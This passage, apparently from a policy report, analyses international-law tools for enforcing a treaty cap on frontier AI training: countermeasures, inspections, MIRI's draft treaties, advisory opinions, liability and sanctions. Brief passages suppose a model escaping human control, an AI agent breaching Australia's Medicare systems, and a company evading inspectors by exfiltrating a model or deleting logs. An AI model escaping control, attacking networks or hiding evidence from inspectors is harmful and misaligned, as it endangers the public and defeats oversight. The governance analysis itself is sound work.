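Proportionality doesn't require equal losses. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this harsher response, partly because of the principle at stake in American aviation policy. But when Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia went too far by diverting most of the river into its own canal. State A could use the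 1978 case to justify suspending a technology agreement over a secret training run, even though it could not put a monetary value on its injury.

These conditions rule out bombing the data centre as a countermeasure. They also make the legality of sabotage by hacking doubtful. State A might lock the company out of its servers for a time, but erasing the only copy of the model would be irreversible. State A could reasonably argue that State B had no right to the model, but a court might reply that the right to press State B to delete it does not entitle State A to delete it itself.

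State A must also lift its countermeasures if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, as long as State B takes part in good faith. This is another reason for a treaty to ban keeping an oversized model. Without such a ban, State B could finish the run, go to court and demand that State A lift its countermeasures while the company used the model.

### Whether uninjured states may join in

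A minor breach of the cap would leave most parties uninjured, and the law is unsettled on whether uninjured parties may take countermeasures.

The International Law Commission found few cases of uninjured states taking countermeasures, and most of those states were Western. European countries, Australia, New Zealand and Canada banned Argentine imports after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. In 1998, European governments banned Yugoslav flights in response to the crisis in Kosovo. Britain first meant to give the twelve months' notice its aviation agreement required, then decided that President Milošević had forfeited the right to that notice because of his human rights record. The Commission concluded in 2001 that uninjured states had "no clearly recognised entitlement" to take countermeasures, and left the question to later practice.

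Recent practice has strengthened the case for letting states take countermeasures against a breach that did not injure them. Since 2022, governments that Russia has not attacked have frozen roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, though they have seldom called this a countermeasure. Supporters of such a right say that a common interest means little if only the victim may defend it. Opponents fear that powerful states would appoint themselves as enforcers. It would be a mistake for an AI treaty to rely on this unsettled right when a sentence in its text could grant or refuse it.

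### Why exceeding the cap in reply may defeat the treaty

The obvious response to State B's large model is for State A to train one too. In a treaty with many parties, this would also breach the cap State A owes to State C and State D, which have done nothing wrong. State A could try to justify its model as a countermeasure against State B, and the International Law Commission says that suspending the same or a related duty is more likely to be proportionate, but that would not excuse the breach towards the other two states.

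Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers another route. It allows parties to suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The United States has not ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as custom. In a treaty with many parties, there are three possibilities:

- All the other parties may agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either with State B alone or among everyone.
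- A specially affected party may suspend it between itself and State B.
- Any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position regarding further performance.

Only the first and third options help a state that wants to exceed the cap lawfully, because a state cannot exceed it in relation to State B alone. The third fits a treaty meant to prevent an arms race well. State A would normally have to notify the other parties and wait three months, except in cases of special urgency, and could not use this option in response to a trivial breach.

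But a lawful response can still be foolish. Suppose, for illustration, that each oversized run carries an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a model nobody can control. If ten other parties each respond to State B's run with one of their own, the total risk rises from 1 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. The new models would remain even if State B deleted its own and returned to the treaty.

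The argument is weaker if State A mainly fears falling behind State B militarily. In that case, State A's own run restores some balance, and threatening one may even deter State B.

In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States then withheld data and notifications, which it called countermeasures, but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. Parties to a compute cap could likewise respond to a breach by withholding reports on their own data centres while keeping to the cap, though this would make cheating harder to detect.

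Chips, trade and access seem better choices. The only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines is Dutch, so the Netherlands could do more to slow State B by refusing maintenance than by training a model. Other states could suspend cloud services, research exchanges or State B's access to models that the parties share. World Trade Organization members must get authorisation before they suspend trade concessions in a dispute under its rules, so a state cutting off chip exports would probably invoke national security instead. Measures already in use also lose their value as threats. The United States has restricted advanced chip sales to China since 2022, so it has less left to withhold after a breach.

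### What withdrawal ends

State B might also leave the treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that a compute cap agreed by China and the members of NATO allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. His main concern is that a state outside the treaty could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so four months' notice would let the parties respond in time. Without such a rival, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

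Notice gives the other parties time but does not prevent the run. State B could announce its withdrawal, keep to the cap for the four-month notice period, and then lawfully carry out its 96-day run, finishing about seven months after giving notice. If it began training on the day it gave notice, the whole run would fall within the notice period and breach the cap.

The parties may also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. Finke gives the example of North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many other parties do not recognise its departure, and some still accuse it of breaking the treaty. An AI treaty that allows withdrawal after "extraordinary events" should specify who decides whether such events have occurred.

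Under article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawing from a treaty ends a state's future duties but, unless the parties agree otherwise, does not affect rights and obligations that arose under the treaty before the withdrawal took effect. After leaving, State B would therefore remain responsible for the secret run. Finke thinks reputation would be the main reason for great powers to comply, and an unresolved claim would keep the old breach on the record.

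State A should still file before the withdrawal takes effect, because the court may not have jurisdiction over a later claim. Colombia gave a year's notice that it was leaving a Latin American treaty on settling disputes. Nicaragua sued it in November 2013, one day before the year ended, and the International Court of Justice held that it had jurisdiction.

### The objection from catastrophe

If a model killed millions of people or permanently escaped human control, no judgment could repair the harm. Compensation depends on a solvent state and a functioning court still existing afterwards. A government that expects its model to make it unbeatable may also not care about later claims. I therefore think reparation can't be relied on for the worst outcomes.

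State A can, however, bring a claim long before any damage occurs. If the treaty requires states to declare data centres, file reports and accept inspections, State A can complain about an undeclared data centre, a missing report or a refused inspection. It would seek access and a halt, which are both still possible at that stage.

Suppose the treaty requires parties to declare large data centres before building them. The company in State B builds one secretly in 120 days, and State A finds it on day 60. State A sends a note, waits two weeks and files its case. If the court acts within four weeks, as it did in South Africa's case against Israel, its order arrives on day 102, before the chips are switched on. If State A finds out only on the tenth day of training, the order arrives on day 52 of the run, when the company has already exceeded the cap five times over. At the slower pace of the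 Costa Rican case, the order would come too late to stop the run.

This reply assumes that someone notices the preparations and that State B obeys the order. If a government is determined to finish the model, an early claim mainly gives other states time and a legal reason to cut off its supply of chips before the data centre has all it needs.

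## Proposed procedures for establishing a breach without a lawsuit

An early claim over an undeclared data centre might stop a training run in time, but State A would still have to accuse State B in its own name, which governments are often unwilling to do. Several treaties therefore let an inspectorate, a committee or a team of experts make the first finding. A state accepts these procedures when it joins the treaty, so it cannot later block them just by refusing to go to court.

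### Asking for an explanation

The mildest procedure begins with a request for clarification. Under article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that doubts another's compliance can ask it to clarify the situation, and the other party must answer within ten days. The request can also go through the Executive Council, a group of 41 governments that oversees the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A government risks relatively little by making a request because it is not yet accusing the other party of a breach.

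The weakness of questioning a suspected state is that the state writes the answer. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries asked Russia about the nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own. In July 2026, Russia's envoy to the OPCW complained that Germany and other states had not answered his requests about alleged chemical incidents in Ukraine, according to the pro-Kremlin site Pravda.ru (2026).

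Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts to deal with such doubts. The United States and the Soviet Union had one from 1972. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty limiting missile defences did not allow one. The United States complained in the commission, Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach only in 1989. It could still dismantle the radar then, but a dispute of that length over State B's training run would continue for more than five years after the run had finished.

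### Challenge inspections

If State A doubts the answer, it needs a way to have the site inspected. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice search of any site on another party's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The inspectors report what they find, and the Council considers whether the state has broken the convention. A similar procedure for AI would remove State A's main difficulty in proving a breach, which is that State B controls the site.

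No party is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and November 2026. Even governments that make very serious accusations ask for other measures. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to its own territory to identify the chemical. In November 2026, it accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the convention forbids, and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible. It also asked the Sudanese government to finish its own investigation into similar allegations there. Both requests appear in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

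States have good reasons not to request an inspection. One that finds nothing embarrasses the state that demanded it and helps the suspect, even if the suspect has moved the evidence. The accuser may have to reveal how it knew where to look, and it can expect a demand to inspect one of its own sites. After 29 years without a request, the first one would also look like a much more serious step than the drafters intended. The power to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

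An AI treaty could use similar inspections fairly soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which add hardware tests and monitoring designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept provisions that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution, "managed access", which lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment if it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. Inspectors in State B could count chips and read power meters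 without access to the weights or training processes. These checks would establish the site's computing capacity, but not what it had been used for.

### The team that identifies users of chemical weapons

Finding a banned chemical does not establish who used it. The United Nations and the OPCW had a joint body that investigated who was responsible for attacks in Syria until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the convention's members, among whom Russia had no veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible itself. The OPCW then set up an Investigation and Identification Team.

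The team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. Syria had refused to let the team in, so the team relied on witnesses, samples and expert analysis. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The members reached a finding against a state, and acted on it, without a claimant, a court or the Security Council. The "reasonable grounds" standard is easier to meet than the fully conclusive proof that the International Court of Justice requires for the most serious charges.

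The penalty does not seem to have changed how President Assad's government behaved. Syria began to cooperate only after his fall in December 2024. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office welcomed the restoration of Syria's rights in October 2026.

The team's mandate is also limited to Syria. OPCW missions confirmed that samples Ukraine gave them contained riot control agents, as LB.ua's *Росія понад 125 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026) reports, but Ukraine was still asking for a mechanism to identify the perpetrators. An AI treaty should give its investigators a general mandate from the start, because once a state is suspected, its allies will vote against creating one.

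A majority can act against a powerful state, but that state may then reject the whole organisation. In November 2026, Russia failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council for the fourth time in a row. It received 46 votes, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111 (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). Russia's envoy had already said that Western countries had taken the OPCW "hostage" (TASS, *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*).

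A large state can also weaken an inspectorate by not paying for it. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026) reports that the United States had not paid most of its 2026 contribution of about €17 million to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's director-general warned that she might have to suspend some monitoring in 2027.

### Findings by nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates the technical finding from the political response. Its inspectors report a suspected breach to the director-general, who passes the report to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Because an official makes the accusation, no government has to damage its relations with the suspected state by being the first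 to accuse it.

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, the agency's board can act if the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. The board does not have to find that diversion took place. A similar rule would help with AI, where inspectors might find 30,000 chips but no usable logs.

The procedure was tested in 1993, when the International Atomic Energy Agency used American satellite images to support its demand for a special inspection of two North Korean sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported the case to the UN Security Council within weeks. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test. The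 agency had detected the problem and made its finding promptly, but the case then went to the Council, where China had a veto.

A board made up of governments may also treat allies more leniently. In 2004, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. The decision was defensible because South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were small, but governments find it easier to reach such a decision about an ally.

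Under the treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, an AI inspectorate would also keep its information about declared training runs confidential unless it determined that a run violated the treaty. It would then have to give every party enough information to judge the breach for itself. State A could use that information in a later lawsuit without exposing a spy. But the rule covers only declared runs, so for State B's secret run the agency would first have to get inside the data centre.

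### A committee to which states report themselves

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, treats many breaches as problems to solve. Its compliance committee consists of ten parties to the treaty. Another party can bring a case to the committee, and so can the treaty's secretariat if the data look wrong. A party can also report itself if it cannot comply despite good-faith efforts. The committee looks for the cause and recommends a response. The annual meeting of the parties can then offer money and technology, issue a caution or suspend treaty rights.

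In 1995, Russia and several of its neighbours said that they would miss the deadline for ending production. The parties offered help on conditions that included export limits, which Russia resented. Russia stopped making the chemicals in 2000 with foreign funding. The committee had made admitting a breach much less shameful, so no one had to accuse these states first.

Leniency for states that report their own breaches could work when an AI regulator learns too late that a company has exceeded the cap. The treaty on If Anyone Builds It already requires a party that discovers a training run over the cap to halt and report it. But the treaty offers nothing in return, and a government that expects the same treatment whether or not it reports may prefer to keep quiet. The parties could promise that if a government reports the run promptly and the model is then deleted, they will respond with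 closer supervision rather than sanctions.

The committee works mainly from figures that governments supply, and a state that is cheating will not report itself. In 2018, scientists using data from air monitoring stations found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to production in eastern China that the country's official figures had not revealed. Emissions fell after China cracked down. A training run releases no distinctive gas that a station in another country can measure, so a similar committee for AI would depend much more on chip records and informants.

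### Independent attribution of cyber attacks

When an AI agent attacks a foreign network, the victim may not know who ran the agent. The RAND report *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposed a global consortium to investigate major cyber attacks. Its members would come from universities and companies, not governments. It would publish its evidence and its level of confidence but would not impose penalties. Microsoft also called for an independent attribution body that year.

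Such a body would help small states that cannot do the forensic work themselves, and its findings would be harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. But governments have not given any organisation this role. Intelligence agencies often hold the best evidence and do not want to share it, and private investigators may have customers in the country they are investigating. Even a reliable technical finding would not settle whether the attack counts as a state's act.

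The consortium would have added little to the Medicare case, because OpenAI told Australia that OpenAI's own agent was responsible. The consortium would be more useful if an agent attacked a hospital from rented servers and no developer came forward.

### Treating a refusal as evidence

Inspections are useful only if refusing one has consequences. Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could either presume that a state's refusal to cooperate indicates a real violation, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal a breach in itself.

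Refusing an inspection is stronger evidence of a breach when innocent states rarely refuse. In the earlier invented example, one detection method flags 650 data centres, of which 160 are breaking the cap and 490 are lawful. Suppose 80 per cent of the violators refuse an inspection, and 20 per cent of the lawful sites also refuse, to protect commercial or military secrets.

- 128 violators refuse.
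- 98 lawful sites also refuse.
- A site that refuses therefore has about a 57 per cent chance of being a violator.

If managed access reassures enough operators that only 5 per cent of lawful sites refuse inspection, the figure rises to about 84 per cent. Protecting secrets during inspections therefore makes a refusal much stronger evidence of a breach.

Iraq shows the danger of treating obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. Under Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002, failing to cooperate fully with weapons inspectors would be a further material breach. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and the American and British governments took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Iraq had broken its duty to cooperate, but the two governments were wrong about the weapons, and their search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion.

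It therefore seems safer to make refusal a separate breach, with its own moderate consequences, and to let the state rebut any presumption about the cap by admitting inspectors. The If Anyone Builds It treaty contains another rule that avoids guessing about guilt. If the agency cannot get enough assurance that certain chips are not being used for banned work, their owner must switch them off, even without proof of cheating, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

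### Inspections and disputes in the draft AI treaties

MIRI wrote the treaty on If Anyone Builds It and later published a second version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention but change who decides on an inspection.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Earlier MIRI draft | Later MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
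| Time to answer a request for clarification | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Automatic, unless three-quarters of the council object | Majority of a 15-member council | Consensus of a council that starts with the United States and China |
| Access to the site | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | Within 24 hours of the call | Within 24 hours of the call |
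| Inspections per party | No fixed limit | 20 a year | 20 a year |

The shorter deadlines are an improvement. If State A raised its concern on the first day of training and the council took a day to decide, inspectors could enter on about day 7, three days before the run passed the cap. If State A used the chemical weapons timetable and waited for an answer, inspectors might not enter until about day 16.

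The voting rule in the later draft undoes much of this. The United States and China would be the only members at first, so requiring consensus apparently lets each block an inspection of its own data centres. The agreement is meant to reflect who holds power over AI. Both countries would also run their own verification programmes, with access to everything the treaty's technical body learns, but these would not give either country a right to enter a building on the other's territory. The earlier draft is better on this point, because eight of the 15 members could approve an inspection and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

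Both versions have two smaller gaps. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, so the inspected state could use up the 24 hours disputing names unless its approval of a standing list is final. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during the wait, but the company can still send a model out over a network cable or delete its logs. The treaty should require the site to preserve its records from the moment the request arrives.

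If the answer or the inspection doesn't settle the matter, the council can collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The dispute article in both drafts leaves these decisions to the council and does not mention a court.

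Baker and colleagues pay more attention to evidence that remains unclear. They list responses in roughly increasing order of severity:

- **A request for clarification**, which may be enough to resolve a misunderstanding.
- **A focused investigation** of the suspicious site, company or group of employees, with more frequent sampling and more analysts.
- **More intrusive checks** than the treaty normally allows, up to letting the inspecting side read the developer's code.
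- **A precautionary pause**, in which some or all of the state's AI clusters shut down while the investigation continues.
- **A partial penalty**, so that a state cannot gain by committing many small violations that nobody can quite prove.

This procedure is better suited than the dispute article in the MIRI drafts to the evidence State A is likely to have, because the council can limit the danger before it decides who is right. A pause is especially useful because two weeks without training would stop a guilty company while doing limited harm to an innocent one. The partial penalty is harder to defend. It treats a 40 per cent chance that a state cheated as if the state had committed 40 per cent of a breach, and governments would probably reject a penalty based on probability alone.

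### Protective action before a finding

Article XII of the earlier MIRI draft goes much further than these procedures. A party with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty may act to stop it, including by sabotaging the project through hacking, seizing chips or destroying hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies the party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The party must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The treaty's council reviews the action and, if it finds the action unjustified, can respond as it would to any other violation.

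Because the council need not find a breach before anyone attacks, the article again leaves that judgement to a single state. The drafters chose this because a committee might still be debating when the training run finished. But State A may be wrong about the data centre, and a later review cannot undo a missile strike. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about much milder measures. If a verification device could also shut down chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

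The legal basis is weak too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run is not an armed attack. The Charter prevails over other treaties where they conflict, so the parties could not agree to set aside its ban on force.

The problem is worse for states that never join the treaty. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would apply the same escalation to them, from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. But a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so these states would not breach it by refusing inspectors or training above the cap. Denying them chips would usually be lawful, but attacking their data centres would need a legal justification from outside the treaty.

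### Asking the court for its opinion

An advisory opinion is not binding, but it does not require the accused state to take part. The General Assembly can request one from the International Court of Justice on any legal question by majority vote, and no state can veto the request or has to consent to it. No state has to show standing or accuse another of breaking the law.

The climate request shows how long this can take. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) traces the request to a group of Pacific law students in 2019. They persuaded their own governments first, and then Vanuatu led a coalition of small island states. The General Assembly adopted the request by consensus in 2023. Ninety-six states spoke at two weeks of hearings, and the court gave its opinion on states' climate duties in July 2025.

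On 20 May 2026 the Assembly voted by 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to call on states to comply with the duties the court had identified. It asked the secretary-general to report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance and put the subject on its agenda for 2028. Like the court's opinion, the resolution isn't binding, but Northeastern University School of Law argues that it signals that states accept the opinion as an accurate statement of the law. The resolution is useful evidence for a future claimant, though 36 states declined to support it, whereas none had objected to putting the question to the court.

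Some of them explained why at a meeting on 4 June, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026). Israel objected that the resolution confused the court's advisory role with its power to decide disputes between consenting states, and might encourage a wide range of new claims. Türkiye abstained partly because it thought the text did not do enough to preserve the opinion's advisory character. Ethiopia also abstained, saying the opinion gave too little weight to equity and development.

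An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice can put pressure on a particular state when the question is narrow enough. Mauritius could not sue Britain over the Chagos Islands without British consent, so the General Assembly asked the court about them in 2017. The court said in 2019 that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Britain rejected the opinion and ignored the six-month deadline the Assembly then set, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand the islands over.

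No government is known to have proposed seeking an advisory opinion on frontier AI. A useful request would cover whether the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm applies to companies that develop frontier models or run AI agents, and what a careful government must do to supervise them. An answer would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. It would not help State A prove that State B's training run took place, because the court has no inspectors and would be reluctant to settle disputed facts about an unwilling state.

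Asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion also carries a risk, because an unclear opinion could leave a claimant worse off than no opinion, since a defendant would quote it. In 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. The court answered in 1996 that it would generally be unlawful, but that the court could not decide whether this was true in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. Governments that describe leadership in AI as a matter of national survival would ask for the same exception.

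States can agree in advance to accept an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice as final. The 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations provides for this in disputes between the organisation and a member. An AI treaty could let its agency, with the General Assembly's authorisation, ask the court what the cap means and commit the parties to accept the answer. The United States has accepted the 1946 clause, but China joined the convention with a reservation against it.

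## Proposed consequences agreed in advance

State A would have less to argue about if the treaty had settled the consequences before anything went wrong. A treaty can make a state pay for harm regardless of fault, or fix the penalty for a breach. It can also require chips and software that block the forbidden act. Governments already use some of these arrangements in other fields, but few have been proposed for AI.

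| Arrangement | Existing use between states | Status for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | Damage by space objects | Suggested for states' AI agents, but only in outline |
| Shared compensation fund | Nuclear accidents | Analogy |
| Trade retaliation set by arbitrators | World Trade Organization | Analogy |
| Money deposited in advance | Iran's account for American claims | Analogy |
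| Sanctions that return automatically | United Nations sanctions on Iran | Analogy |
| Chips that need other parties' approval | None known | Proposed |
| Agents that refuse to breach a treaty | None known | Proposed |

### Liability for falling satellites

The clearest example of liability without fault is the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972). Under article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless or broke a rule. Fault matters only for damage to other objects in space.

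The convention also avoids most arguments about attribution. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A host state can therefore be liable for a private company's rocket. If several states qualify, the claimant can recover the whole sum from any of them, and they divide the cost among themselves.

A claimant normally has one year to present its claim. If a further year of negotiation produces no settlement, either side can require a three-member claims commission. The other side cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint a member, because the chairman can then decide the claim alone. The commission's award binds the two states only if they have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which they must consider in good faith.

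By 2005, states had applied these liability rules only once, according to the entry *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* in the LegaCarta treaty database. On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs.

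Canada's statement of claim appears in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), published by Japan's space agency, JAXA. The search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million, of which it claimed C$6,041,174.70. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in April 1981, about half the claim and a fifth of the cost.

Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain in *After the Fall* that Canada claimed only what it had spent beyond its normal costs for staff and equipment. It asked for no interest and left out the cost of American help. They also note that the settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

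Because liability was absolute, Canada did not have to prove fault, but the two states could still dispute whether there was damage. The convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, and the debris had hurt nobody. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made land unfit for use, and that it had a duty to limit the harm by cleaning up. The Soviet Union could have replied that Canada spent much of the money searching for debris and preventing harm that never happened. Canada also claimed that the satellite's mere entry violated its sovereignty, an argument that Schwartz and Berlin consider extremely weak.

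During the Cold War, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million for the crash of its satellite Cosmos 954, without going to court. It paid other governments nothing after Chernobyl, where no comparable treaty applied. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the Space Liability Convention, because C$3 million was an easy sum to pay.

### Nuclear caps and funds

Under the nuclear liability treaties, claims mostly go against the plant's operator, not its government. The operator must pay regardless of fault, but only up to a limit, and must carry insurance or other financial security. Victims normally sue in the courts of one country.

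Some of these treaties add public money. Under the revised Paris and Brussels conventions, which cover much of western Europe, the operator provides at least €700 million. If necessary, the state where the plant is located raises the total to €1.2 billion, and all the parties together raise it to €1.5 billion. Under a separate worldwide convention, states contribute to a fund mainly in proportion to their nuclear capacity.

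A cap on liability makes the risk easier to insure and the treaty easier to sign, but somebody else must bear any loss above it. The owner of the Fukushima plant has paid more than ten trillion yen (tens of billions of dollars) in compensation. Japanese law set no limit on its liability, but the government had to finance the payments.

### What an AI version would have to define

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could create a liability regime for their AI agents like the one for space objects. One possible model is the rule in domestic law that owners pay for harm done by their animals. According to the paper, negotiating such a regime would probably take too long for it to help much in the near term.

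Defining damage might be the hardest part of the drafting. If an agent disabled State A's hospitals, the space convention's definition would cover the deaths and injuries, but it would fit the Medicare breach badly because the agent destroyed nothing. An AI treaty would need to mention the cost of investigating an intrusion and securing the system, or Australia would face the same argument Canada did. It would also have to deal with stolen secrets and lost income.

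The secret training run would trigger no payment until the model hurt someone. Liability for damage would therefore complement a compute cap but could not replace it.

The treaty would then have to decide who pays. A model might be trained in one country and run on servers in another, on instructions from someone in a third. The space convention's approach would make all three states liable. But unlike a satellite, which is launched once, a published model can be used by thousands of people unknown to the developer's home state. That state would probably refuse liability for what all those users do. It might accept liability for agents that it runs itself, or that companies run from its territory.

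A fund would help when nobody can identify the agent. Suppose the parties paid $100 a year for each AI chip on their territory. With roughly 20 million chips in the world, this would raise $2 billion a year, including $3 million for the 30,000 chips in State B. The fund could pay victims before their government had proved anything against State B, then take over their claim and try to recover the money from whichever state was responsible. But a levy on declared chips gives governments another reason not to declare them.

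### Trade retaliation set by arbitrators

World Trade Organization rules fix the form of the penalty in advance, and arbitrators set its annual limit if the losing side objects to the amount. Arbitrators allowed the United States to impose about $7.5 billion a year in countermeasures over European support for Airbus in 2019, and allowed the European Union about $4 billion a year over American support for Boeing in 2020. Both disputes began in 2004, and the two sides suspended their tariffs for five years in 2021.

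Permission to retaliate is less useful to a small economy. Antigua won the right to withhold $21 million a year in benefits from the United States in a dispute over online gambling, but never used it. Brazil did better in a dispute over cotton subsidies. It threatened to suspend protection for American intellectual property, and from 2010 the United States paid about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers.

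Retaliation is usually limited to the value of the trade that the winning state has lost. State A has lost no trade because of State B's training run, so this limit would allow it no retaliation. In 2002, arbitrators in a case about American tax breaks for exporters let the European Union retaliate up to the full value of the subsidy, about $4 billion a year, instead of its own losses. An AI treaty could follow this model and base the penalty on the size of the run. If the penalty were ten times the estimated $140 million cost of State B's run, State A could impose tariffs worth $1.4 billion. The inspectorates and councils in the draft treaties would still have to find that the breach took place.

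### Deposits and other security

A state can also hand over the money before any dispute arises. When Iran and the United States settled the Tehran hostage crisis in 1981, they created a tribunal in The Hague for claims between them. Iran put $1 billion of its frozen assets into an account to pay awards to Americans, and promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Successful claimants collected their awards from the account and did not have to search for Iranian property. Iran later let the balance fall below the minimum, and in 2000 the tribunal found that it had broken its promise.

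Parties to a compute cap could each leave a deposit with a neutral bank and forfeit it for a serious breach. In a simple model, the deposit deters cheating if

*qD* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of a finding against the cheat, *D* is the deposit and *G* is the gain from cheating. If State B expects to gain $2 billion and sees a 40 per cent chance of a finding, the deposit must exceed $5 billion. No deposit would deter a government that expects its model to give it a decisive military advantage.

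If the agency took a state's deposit whenever it was 84 per cent sure of a violation, as in the earlier example with two alarms, about one forfeiture in six would fall on an innocent state. It would be fairer to freeze the deposit at that point and transfer it only after a full hearing.

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It requires no cash deposit, but Article XV sets a similar condition for leaving. A departing state must give a year's notice and, during that year, either place its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. This security is weak because the state holds it until it leaves, and a government that withdraws in the belief that its supreme interests are at risk is unlikely to give up its chips.

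Governments can also decide not to apply a penalty they agreed in advance. In 2016 European Union governments found that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce their budget deficits, then set both fines at zero.

### The return of United Nations sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came with an unusual mechanism, which diplomats called "snapback", that prevented Iran's allies from vetoing the return of sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted earlier sanctions but allowed any state participating in the agreement to notify the Council of significant non-performance. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that continued relief.

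Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, saying that Iran held more than 40 times the enriched uranium the agreement allowed. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments on sanctions relief and had not properly used the agreement's dispute procedure. In October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired, so in their view no United Nations sanctions remained.

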